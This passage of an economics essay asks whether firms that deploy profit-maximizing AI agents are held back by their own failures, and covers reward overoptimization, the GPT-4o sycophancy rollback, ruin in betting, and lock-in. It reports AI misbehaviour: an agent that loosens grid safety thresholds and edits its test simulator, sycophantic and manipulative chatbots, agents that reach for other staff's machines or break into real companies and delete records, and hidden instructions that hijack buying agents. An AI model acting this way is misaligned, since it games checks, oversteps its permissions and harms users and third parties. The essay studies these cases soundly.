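A firm can also collect fresh feedback as the chatbot changes. If it retrains its reward model k times along the way, Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula gains an extra term, βd log k, which puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues expected it to hold only up to some value of k.

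None of these methods is especially expensive for a large firm. Coste and colleagues chose theirs partly because training several copies of a reward model costs much less than building a bigger one.

### What more feedback buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much harder a firm can usefully optimize when it has more feedback. They modelled the true quality of possible answers as random draws from a bell curve and proved that the average gain over the starting model can't exceed

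σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, so it is large when good answers are much better than average ones. K is the KL divergence the firm allows (d² in Gao and colleagues' notation). M is the number of comparisons in the feedback data, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a given question. "Min" takes the smaller of the two quantities.

However good the feedback, a chatbot that stays close to its starting behaviour can improve by at most σ√(2K). The data also limit improvement, because M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the question. The firm has learned nothing about any other answer, so it can do no better than pick the best of the relevant answers it has compared. The best of 2pM draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above average.

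Suppose σ = 1 and 1% of answers are relevant to any one question. With 600 comparisons, the data limit the gain to about 2.3, which the firm can reach with K = 2.6, roughly equivalent to choosing the best of 34 answers. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit is about 4.2 and K can rise to 8.7, or roughly the best of 16,000. Increasing K further can't raise the limit and risks following the reward model's mistakes, so Aouad and colleagues advise firms to set K near log(pM).

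They tested the prediction using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model standing in for the truth. For their smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain and one based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line explained only 57.1%, so the gains clearly slow down as the data grow. The pattern was similar when about a third of the labels were wrong.

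More data therefore weakens the self-limiting effect for well-resourced deployers. A defector with hundreds of thousands of comparisons can optimize further than one with a few hundred, which soon has to stop. But 500 times as much data less than doubles the limit, so the larger firm's lead in quality is much smaller than its lead in data.

This assumes the feedback is right on average. In these experiments, the wrong labels were random mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If users consistently prefer something that is bad for the firm, more comparisons will only train the reward model to predict that preference more accurately.

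### Agents that are too good at their goal

A chatbot that overoptimizes writes worse answers, but an agent that controls equipment could do far more damage. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers an agent that understands its environment well enough to find the best possible plan for whatever objective it has. In the paper's example, an electricity company has an agent maintain its grid software and scores it on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. It scores very well, but the grid is now at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

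An incompetent agent would be much safer, since it would struggle to get a single change accepted. A company that thought of this particular trick could forbid it, but a very capable agent has too many others for the company to forbid them all.

Their main theorem gives the minimum information about the designer's real preferences that the objective must contain for such an agent to stay above a chosen safety threshold. This minimum is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective has to cover. It has to cover many because any particular outcome will probably be unachievable. For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for one outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes, which is more information than any firm could supply.

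The answer depends heavily on those guesses. Suppose the best possible result is worth 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and an agent pursuing an unrelated goal would achieve almost nothing of value (0.01 in the formula). Suppose also that any given outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable. The theorem's minimum is then only about 2.3 million bits, though the real requirement may be higher. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the firm would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is nearly eight times Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset, but a big chatbot company could probably collect it.

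The theorem also rests on strong assumptions. Learning how good one outcome is must reveal nothing about any other, although a second version allows for groups of equally good outcomes. The designer's preferences must be unrelated to what is achievable. Most importantly for firms, the designer must fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment and never correct it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a shop owner who reads the accounts every Friday and changes the agent's instructions. Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of continual correction as one way to reduce the risk.

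Their other suggestion is to limit the agent's capabilities. They proved that, however little information an objective can contain about the designer's preferences, some objective and some level of optimization will beat the starting point. The proof assumes only that some default ways of acting are better than others. They call this result Goldilocks' Law. An agent with the right limit is more valuable than either no agent or an unlimited one that ends in catastrophe. This is the same hump that Gao and colleagues measured, but the theorem doesn't locate the top. A firm would have to find it by trial and error, which is tolerable when the agent runs a vending machine but not when it runs a power grid.

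### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI overoptimized GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it updated the model. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

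Before the launch, the model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and decided to trust the users.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

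This looks like a self-limiting mistake. OpenAI gave too much influence to thumbs-up ratings, which had been a useful signal, and reversed the update within days because its own customers disliked the result. But neither of OpenAI's accounts of the update gives figures for lost users or revenue, so it may have embarrassed the company without reducing its profit.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give more reason for doubt. Four employees told the reporters that users in the trial had been more likely to return to the new version every day. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. OpenAI restored a version from late March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted was also sycophantic, but going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

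OpenAI replaced it in August with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that the new model was colder. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The backlash had quickly led OpenAI to remove the most blatant flattery, but the company still faced commercial pressure to offer a chatbot that people found warm and agreeable.

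### When only other people lose

Harder optimization hurts a defecting firm only when the proxy diverges from the firm's own profit. If the proxy diverges only from other people's interests, profit keeps rising with harder optimization. A shop agent that gives away snacks to get better ratings costs its owner money, so the owner will stop it. But an agent that has waste dumped in the next street keeps increasing its owner's profit.

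The theorems about catastrophe have the same gap. A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), calls an agent's performance detrimental if it falls below what the designer would have had without an agent. The paper measures performance by the designer's preferences, so harm to third parties doesn't in itself count if the designer cares only about profit.

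Sycophancy can harm third parties in this way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Some got a model that endorsed their actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the rest got one that didn't. People who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

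The friend or relative on the other side of the argument may never have used the chatbot, and every measure that the company would normally watch improves. (The study measured what people intended to do right after one conversation, so some of them may have apologized anyway, or gone off the chatbot later.)

Harming customers can also have almost no effect on profit if very few of them are harmed. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. A firm that lost all of those users would keep the other 98%, and its average ratings would look fine. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis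 or mania in 0.07% of ChatGPT users, equivalent to 560,000 people. That figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms, but if all of them had left, the company would have lost very little revenue.

Choosing a proxy that better tracks the firm's interests doesn't solve this problem. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company cares less about time spent than about usefulness, but also watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are probably a better guide to subscription revenue than a thumbs-up, but the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew had done well on daily returns too. Longer trials, which some advertising and social platforms have run, can reveal delayed losses to the firm, but not harms that fall only on others.

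The same goes for more feedback and better reward models. They help a firm get more of whatever it chooses to measure, so a defector that uses them to track profit more accurately will make fewer mistakes that hurt its own business. Its agent might still make more false claims as it wins more customers, as most of El and Zou's trained models did, and the defector would have less reason to restrain it.

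## Can one failure wipe out a maximizer's gains?

One failure can wipe out everything a maximizing agent has earned, and sometimes the firm that deployed it. A firm can notice a slow fall in quality and stop in time, but it may get no warning of a sudden loss. The risk of such losses doesn't necessarily protect the market. If many firms gamble, a few will get lucky, and those few can hold most of the market's wealth for a while after nearly all the others have failed.

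### Staking too much on a good bet

Suppose a shop's agent can stake any part of the shop's money each month on a deal with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so an agent that maximizes the expected bank balance will stake everything every month until a deal eventually fails and the shop loses all its money.

A shop that wants steady growth should stake less. In the 1950s John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. If a firm stakes a share f of its money, each win multiplies its wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f. About 60% of rounds are wins, so the long-run growth rate per round is

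g(f) = 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 0.2, so the Kelly stake for this bet is 20% of current wealth.

| Share staked each round | Average growth per round | Typical growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 39% | 7.8% | about 0 |
| 60% | 12.0% | −8.1% |
| 100% | 20.0% | ruin |

A few enormous winners raise the average above the result for a typical firm, which has the usual mix of wins and losses, and the gap widens quickly. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) calculated that $25 bet using the Kelly criterion for 300 rounds grows to an average of more than $3.2 million, but a median of about $10,500.

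They also tested the bet on 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals. Each got $25 and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin that they knew came up heads 60% of the time, with a maximum payout of $250. Betting a steady 10% to 20% of their money on each flip would have reached the maximum about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the players reached it, and 28% went bust. Their average stake was within that range, at 15%, but 18 of them bet everything on a single flip at some point. An agent that is usually careful can likewise ruin its deployer with one such bet.

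### A thousand firms that stake everything

Now suppose 1,000 firms stake everything each round and another 1,000 stake 20%. Each starts with $1 million, and each firm's bets are independent of the others'. These are the expected results:

| Rounds | All-in firms left | Total wealth, all-in firms | Total wealth, Kelly firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| 5 | 78 | $2,488m | $1,217m |
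| 10 | 6 | $6,192m | $1,480m |
| 14 | 0.8 | $12,839m | $1,732m |
| 20 | 0.04 | $38,338m | $2,191m |

After 10 rounds, about 994 of the all-in firms have failed, yet the six survivors hold about four times as much as all 1,000 Kelly firms. Just two survivors would hold more than all the Kelly firms combined, and there is a 98% chance of at least two.

By round 14, the expected total is a poor guide to what will happen. There is a 46% chance that every all-in firm has failed. Otherwise, at least one survives with more than nine times the combined wealth of the Kelly firms. By round 20, the chance that every all-in firm has failed is 96%. Defection can therefore ruin almost every firm that tries it, while the survivors still dominate the market for a while, perhaps long enough for rivals to copy them.

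The winners can also stop gambling. If the 78 firms left after round 5 switch to the Kelly stake, they keep about twice the wealth of the firms that were careful from the start, and both groups then grow at the same average rate. A defector that restrains its agents after a few lucky years could keep its lead for good.

The outcome depends heavily on whether the firms' bets are independent. If they all deploy the same AI model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, they win or lose together. The expected totals don't change, but there is now a 99.4% chance that all 1,000 all-in firms have failed by round 10. The careful firms then take over the market, provided the crash doesn't also ruin their customers.

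A defector's investors may worry less about ruin than its managers do. An investor who puts $1 million into each of the 1,000 all-in firms is very likely to be richer after 10 rounds than one who backs the careful firms. Similarly, *Generalizing the Kelly Strategy* (Viswanathan, 2016) shows that it can be rational for Haghani and Dewey's players to stake more than Kelly if they have wealth outside the game. Investors who own small parts of many firms may want each firm to take risks that would be reckless for a family with one shop, especially if they expect a government to rescue the losers, as governments did with some banks in 2008.

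### Which investors survive

In the example above, the odds stay the same however much money the gamblers have, but in most markets they get worse as more money goes into the same bet. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe a result they proved in 1992 for markets of this kind. If one investor's share of total wealth has the highest expected growth rate, that investor eventually owns everything. An investor can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing the savings among the possible outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

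For example, suppose two investors with $50 each bet on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and those who backed the winning side split the pot in proportion to their stakes on it. The careful investor puts $30 on heads and $20 on tails, while the gambler puts all $50 on heads. If the coin lands heads, the gambler gets $62.50 and the careful investor gets $37.50. After a second head, the gambler has about $74. But the first tail gives the careful investor the whole $100.

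The gambler is certain to lose eventually, but has a 36% chance of owning almost three-quarters of the market first. The result also depends on some investor knowing the true probabilities, which nobody does for a new kind of AI agent.

Later work by Blume and Easley makes caution look less important. If investors can bet on every possible outcome and choose how much to save, their survival depends on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on their attitude to risk. However, this result excludes all-in gamblers, because *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) assumes that investors always keep some wealth for every outcome they think possible. It suggests that defectors in such markets lose out mainly by misjudging the odds, and that one who knowingly takes large risks but always keeps a reserve may survive.

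Even investors who misjudge the odds may survive when some bets are unavailable. Overoptimistic investors can then push asset prices so high that well-informed ones reasonably spend more now and save less. Blume and Easley explain that the well-informed investors can lose their place in the market as a result. Real markets probably have such gaps, since nobody can easily bet on whether a particular firm's AI agent will go wrong.

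### Why profit-maximizing firms tend to fail

*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) contradicts economists' long-standing argument that competition leaves only the firms that maximize profit because the rest lose money and close. In the paper's model, a firm's earnings vary randomly around an average, and the firm fails if its reserves run out. The owner decides how much money to take out and when. A profit-maximizing owner maximizes the expected total of these payouts, counting later payouts for less than earlier ones.

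Such an owner lets reserves build up to a certain level and takes out everything above it, because money beyond that point is worth more to the owner paid out than kept in the firm. Since the reserves never exceed that level, a long enough run of losses will exhaust them, and given unlimited time such a run is certain to happen.

It can take a long time for a firm to fail, though. For example, a firm might earn $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the owner discounts future payouts at 5% a year, the best reserve in the simplest version of the model is about $84 million, and a firm that starts with this much lasts about 120 years on average. If the owner is more impatient and uses 20%, the best reserve falls to $36 million and the firm lasts about six and a half years.

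An owner who takes out a fixed amount each year, smaller than average earnings, gives the firm a chance of never failing:

1 − exp(−2(m − w)y/s)

Here m is average yearly earnings, w is the yearly payout, y is the starting reserve and s is the variance of yearly earnings. With the $84 million reserve and a payout of $5 million a year, the firm has an 88% chance of surviving forever. But at a 5% discount rate those payouts are worth at most $100 million to the owner today, compared with $200 million under the profit-maximizing policy. The owner would have to give up at least half the firm's value to make it last, and many owners would reasonably let it fail instead.

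This kind of failure comes from thin reserves, not wild gambles. Dutta and Radner's profit maximizer becomes more cautious as its reserves shrink. An AI agent told to maximize its bank balance never pays out the money, but it may stake all of it. A defector could have both problems if its owner empties the account each month and its agent gambles with what is left.

Dutta and Radner also found that, after a long time, nearly all surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profit. This requires investors to fund some firms that don't maximize profit, which they will do if the most productive firms can pay the going rate of return with money left over. If anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, only profit maximizers would get funding, but the result holds if there is any delay in copying.

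Other assumptions are more doubtful for AI deployers. The model leaves out takeovers and competition for customers, so a maximizing firm can't undercut its careful rivals before it fails. The model also assumes that each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before, which may not hold for a firm that can reinvest its gains in more agents.

Some models favour the maximizers. Blume and Easley studied firms that grow only by reinvesting their earnings and found that only profit maximizers remain once the market settles down. But the market may never settle down, because prices change as firms grow, and inefficient firms can sometimes drive out efficient ones. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, adds that a firm with market power may improve its position by giving up some profit to hurt its rivals more. A defector whose agents start a ruinous price war could therefore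 outlast restrained firms, even though the war costs it money too.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, an automated trading system at the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Until then, Knight had accounted for around 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a detailed account of the failure, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

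Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. It still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped this code when it had filled an order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the old code. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed one. The new software reused the old code's on-switch, so the setting that started the new software on seven servers started the old code on the eighth.

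When the market opened, that server kept sending orders without checking whether it had already filled them. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74.

Knight had several chances to prevent this. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but staff generally didn't read such messages. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. Its engineers then removed the new software from the seven healthy servers, and this started the old code on those too.

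Small losses might teach firms to restrain their agents before a large one comes, but Knight learned too narrow a lesson from a smaller failure the previous October. It had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in the live market, and it fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could send bad orders.

Because the counter was missing, the router had no level at which to stop trading. The case shows how fast an automated system can lose money in that state, even though the router wasn't a maximizing agent. A working $2 million limit would probably have cut the loss to a tiny fraction of its actual size. This supports hard limits more than modest goals, because Knight's customers had asked only for small trades.

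The loss ended Knight's independence. Its parent company merged with the trading firm GETCO 11 months later, and the broker continued as part of the combined group. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of its trading loss.

### AI agents that broke into things

Failures by AI agents in 2026 have been less expensive for the companies responsible, partly because the worst harm fell on others. OpenAI had a near miss with an agent built for long tasks, and suspended its staff's access after the agent took actions they hadn't asked for. According to IT Brief New Zealand, the agent once found many stuck programs and issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before it could run. In another case, OpenAI reported, the agent noticed that something was missing and tried, without a good reason, to get into other employees' machines.

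OpenAI restored limited access after adding a system to monitor the agent. It started with strict controls, then adjusted them because they interrupted too much harmless work. The failure delayed OpenAI somewhat and probably made the agent safer, much as one would expect if breaking ranks is self-limiting. But the people at risk were OpenAI's own staff, who could complain directly to those in charge.

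Anthropic's models did more damage to outsiders. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that four of them had entered real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. One model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Another mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, copied the company's user data and deleted records.

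These models had a goal, almost no limits on how to reach it, and instructions that didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away signs that the targets were real. When Anthropic reran parts of one incident with clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Clearer limits on methods would probably have prevented some of the harm, although Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued until it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet.

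In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also missed one of the four incidents, from January 2026, when it first searched about 141,000 records of its tests, and found it only in August. That failure could do little to change the company's behavior during the seven months it went unnoticed.

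OpenAI responded to its own incidents by pausing some of its work. In August 2026, it announced that it had paused some AI development for two weeks, its first such pause for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). It had judged that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and an OpenAI model had been involved in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how OpenAI moved this work offline and had its strongest models look for ways out.

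A company that pauses loses time, and its rivals don't have to wait. Anthropic argued in August that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. Both the delay and the extra computing make breaking ranks more attractive to a firm that hasn't had a failure of its own.

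Neither company seems to have lost its position by August. Both were still releasing models and preparing to go public, according to The Next Web. But that was too early to show the effect of OpenAI's second pause or Anthropic's fuller account of its incidents, and a company can lose contracts and still go public.

Some observers suspected that the publicity helped Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quoted the analyst Chirag Mehta joking that Anthropic was boasting of having broken into more companies than OpenAI. A joke is weak evidence of what customers think, but if some buyers take a break-in as proof that a model is powerful, an accident that harms other companies could bring its developer new business.

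## Do early gains compound and lock in?

Early gains compound when a defector can use this year's extra profit to gain a further advantage next year. They lock in when its rivals can no longer catch up. Both can happen, but a small advantage takes decades to change a market, and the first firms in a market have often lost it to later entrants. This does little to protect the restraint norm, since the later entrants may win by copying the defector.

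A defector can build on its lead by reinvesting profits, learning from experience, keeping customers or using its size to influence the law. Restrained rivals can do most of this too, so the lead lasts only if they can't or won't keep up.

### How fast a lead grows

Suppose a defector's sales grow faster than its rivals' by a steady proportion a. If a is 5%, then in a year when rivals grow by 10%, the defector grows by 15.5%. A defector that starts with a share x₀ of the market has a share x after t years, where

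x/(1 − x) = x₀/(1 − x₀) × (1 + a)^t

The table shows what happens to a defector that starts with 10% of the market.

| Yearly growth advantage | Share after 5 years | Share after 10 years | Years to reach half the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10.9% | 11.9% | 111 |
| 5% | 12.4% | 15.3% | 45 |
| 10% | 15.2% | 22.4% | 23 |
| 20% | 21.7% | 40.8% | 12 |
| 50% | 45.8% | 86.5% | 5 |

If the defector has a 5% advantage, rivals and regulators have decades to respond, but if it has a 50% advantage, they have about five years. How long the advantage lasts matters as much as its size. If a 20% advantage disappears after two years, the defector's share stops growing at 13.8% of the market, though it may keep that share.

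The experiments with AI agents mostly measured one-off gains, not growth rates. For example, El and Zou's trained model made 28% more sales in a head-to-head contest. That would raise a firm's sales once, and the gain would last until a rival trained its own model. The refunds that Opus 5 withheld in Vending-Bench Arena came to about 1.5% of its yearly balance. If a defector had only that advantage and put all of it into growth every year, its share would rise from 10% to 11.4% in a decade.

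### Reinvesting profits

In the second invented market above, the first defector earns $600 a week and a restrained owner earns $500. If a new shop costs $50,000 and both owners save everything, the defector can open a second shop after 83 weeks and the restrained owner after 100. With two shops each, they save twice as fast. The defector opens a third shop after 125 weeks and the restrained owner after 150, so the lead has grown from 17 weeks to 25.

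A bank could end that lead by lending the restrained owner $50,000 on the first day. Reinvested profit therefore matters most when outsiders won't fund restrained firms. The lead may also end if the defector runs out of good locations, its owner takes the profits out, or its agent loses them on one bad bet and ruins the firm.

Firms that sell software or services may run into limits later than shops do, because they can add agents by buying more computing power. Restraint can make each agent more expensive. For instance, OpenAI's new safety monitoring has a 20% computing overhead, and a deployer with that overhead could run about a sixth fewer agents on the same budget.

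However, a firm can still grow when its agents have modest targets. An owner whose agent stops at $500 a week can open a second shop and give it another agent with the same target. This works as long as the target applies to each agent separately and the owner still wants to expand.

### Learning from experience

A shop agent that serves more customers learns more about which products sell and which suppliers cheat. The economist W. Brian Arthur described this kind of learning in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. His example was supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once designers had experience of them in flight. A defector could use what it learns to win more customers, who then supply more data.

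This loop weakens as the data accumulate. In Aouad and colleagues' model, giving a firm 500 times as much feedback less than doubled its maximum gain from optimization. Rivals can also benefit from the same lessons, because a developer's improvements to an AI model reach every firm that rents it, whether restrained or maximizing. A defector can keep its customer and supplier records private, but a better model may make much of its experience with the old one worthless.

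### Keeping customers

Some products become more valuable to each user as more people use them, which economists call a network effect. EH.net's article on *path dependence* gives the example of track gauge, which is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Customers may also stay with a supplier because of switching costs, the money and effort it takes to change. Neither effect does much to keep a vending machine's customers. A firm that uses another company's agents to handle its accounts would find it much harder to leave, because it would have to move its records and check a new agent's work before trusting it.

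Common technical standards make it easier to switch agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) lists several, including Anthropic's protocol for connecting agents to tools and Google's for letting them communicate. More than 60 organizations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped develop a Google protocol for payments. These standards may let a client replace one agent with another without rebuilding every connection, although they don't transfer what the old agent learned.

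Customers could also use their own agents to shop around. An agent doesn't get bored, so it could in principle compare every supplier before every purchase, and sellers couldn't rely on customers returning out of habit. Bansal and colleagues tested this at Microsoft in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had to find the lowest-priced restaurant or contractor that met all the customer's requirements. It could search, ask questions, receive offers from the businesses' agents and pay.

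The buying agents barely compared offers. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but it was smallest when GPT-4.1 chose among contractors, accepting 60% of first offers and 13.3% of third offers. The order of the search results mattered much less. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions, the stronger models chose each about equally often.

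The researchers told these agents to get their customers the best deal, but the agents behaved like satisficers and took the first acceptable offer. When searches returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

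This bias favours the fastest seller, which isn't necessarily the oldest or largest. A newcomer with a faster agent could take sales from an established firm, so speed creates a lasting lead only if the leader can keep paying for faster agents than its rivals have.

Restrained firms could still lose a lot of money. If a shop's agent has to ask a human before making an offer, it will often answer last and lose almost every contested sale. The shop would then lose far more than the Vending-Bench agents seemed to lose by being honest. Its owner could avoid most of this loss by setting limits the agent can check instantly, such as a fixed list of approved prices, and requiring human approval only for unusual orders.

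Dishonest sellers did well only against some buying agents. Bansal and colleagues had businesses invent awards, make up reviews or hide instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tricks, while hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments to the dishonest business. A defector that relies on such tricks could lose its advantage when its customers upgrade their agents.

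All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and an instruction to wait for several offers might fix much of the problem. The simulated market also had no memory, so customers couldn't return to a business that had served them well or avoid one that had cheated them. The experiment therefore can't show whether early sales turn into loyal customers.

### When one method captures the market

A whole market can also settle on a method that nobody owns. Arthur's best-known model of this, from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), fits the choice between maximizing and restrained agents quite well, because any deployer can tell an agent to maximize.

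In the model, users replace an old technology one at a time and in random order. Each picks whichever of two new technologies is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps it. Half of the users naturally prefer one technology and half the other, but each adoption makes the chosen technology better for everyone who comes later.

Suppose bold deployers naturally earn b dollars a week more with maximizing agents, cautious deployers earn c dollars more with restrained ones, and each adoption adds k dollars to the payoff from that kind of agent. (Arthur lets k differ between the two groups.) If M deployers have chosen maximizing agents and R have chosen restrained ones, then

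maximizing agents capture the market once M − R > c/k

restrained agents capture the market once R − M > b/k

Once the leading method has improved enough, even deployers who would otherwise prefer the other one choose it. Each new adoption then widens the lead.

With b = $60, c = $100 and k = $10, maximizing agents win once they are 11 adoptions ahead, and restrained agents win once they are 7 ahead. Until then, each arrival is equally likely to move the lead up or down by one. Maximizing agents therefore have a 7/(7 + 11), or 39%, chance of winning, and the contest takes 77 adoptions on average. Nobody could predict the winner from the payoffs alone, because the outcome also depends on the order in which adopters happen to arrive.

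The winner may also be the worse option in the long run. Suppose maximizing agents initially earn their deployers $500 a week, rising by $5 with each adoption, while restrained agents initially earn $480, rising by $10. If all deployers are alike, the first chooses a maximizing agent and so does everyone after it. After 10 adoptions, maximizing agents earn $550 a week, but restrained agents would have earned $580 if the first 10 deployers had chosen them.

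Lock-in is much easier to prevent early. In the example with bold and cautious deployers, a small subsidy for restrained agents can change the outcome before either type of agent locks in. Once maximizing agents are 50 adoptions ahead, even a cautious deployer earns $400 a week more with them, so only a subsidy of more than $400 a week would persuade it to choose restrained agents.

Lock-in depends on payoffs that keep rising with adoption. Arthur notes that hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the best dam sites fill up, so it shares the market with other sources. Two technologies can also coexist if improvements level off. Maximizing agents might well become less profitable as they spread, for example because they compete for the same customers or make shoppers suspicious.

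Margolis and Liebowitz objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* that lock-in rarely means a market has made an avoidable mistake. History sometimes settles a choice harmlessly, such as which side of the road to drive on. People also regret choices that looked right at the time. A market fails only if it stays with a worse option when people know of a better one that is worth the cost of switching, and they argued that this requires highly implausible assumptions. Somebody can usually profit by organizing a switch whose benefits exceed its costs.

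This objection is much weaker when the harm falls on third parties. Neighbours who live with a shop's dumped waste would gain if the shop switched to a restrained agent, but the shop wouldn't, and the neighbours may have no practical way to pay it to switch. A switch can also be hard to organize when the deployers themselves would gain. In the second invented market, more than three-quarters of the shops would have to return to restraint together.

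### What happened to first movers

Lieberman and Montgomery's 1988 review of first-mover advantages gave reasons to expect that early gains will last and reasons to expect that they will fade. A first mover can stay ahead in technology or tie up scarce assets. But later firms can copy its work at lower cost, technology and customers' needs can change, and the first mover may be slow to adapt.

Most early studies found that pioneers did very well, with about 29% of the market on average. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, doubted this figure because the main databases left out firms that had failed, and because 52% of firms in one database described themselves as pioneers. They instead used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories, and reported detailed results for 36 of the categories. They compared the first firm to sell each product with the early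 leader, the firm with the largest share when the market began to grow.

| | First to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still led the market | 11% | 53% |

Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers. Chux, for instance, sold the first disposable diapers in 1950, but Procter & Gamble entered in 1961 and its brands, Pampers and Luvs, came to lead the market. The pioneers' true record may be even worse, because Golder and Tellis deliberately included some categories likely to favour pioneers.

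These figures are only a rough guide, because a defector may be the first to use a method without being the first to sell a product. They suggest that the first firm to deploy maximizing agents has a good chance of failing, and that a better-funded firm may then succeed with the same method. If that happened, someone who watched only the first firm would conclude that defection was self-limiting, even though the method was spreading through the market.

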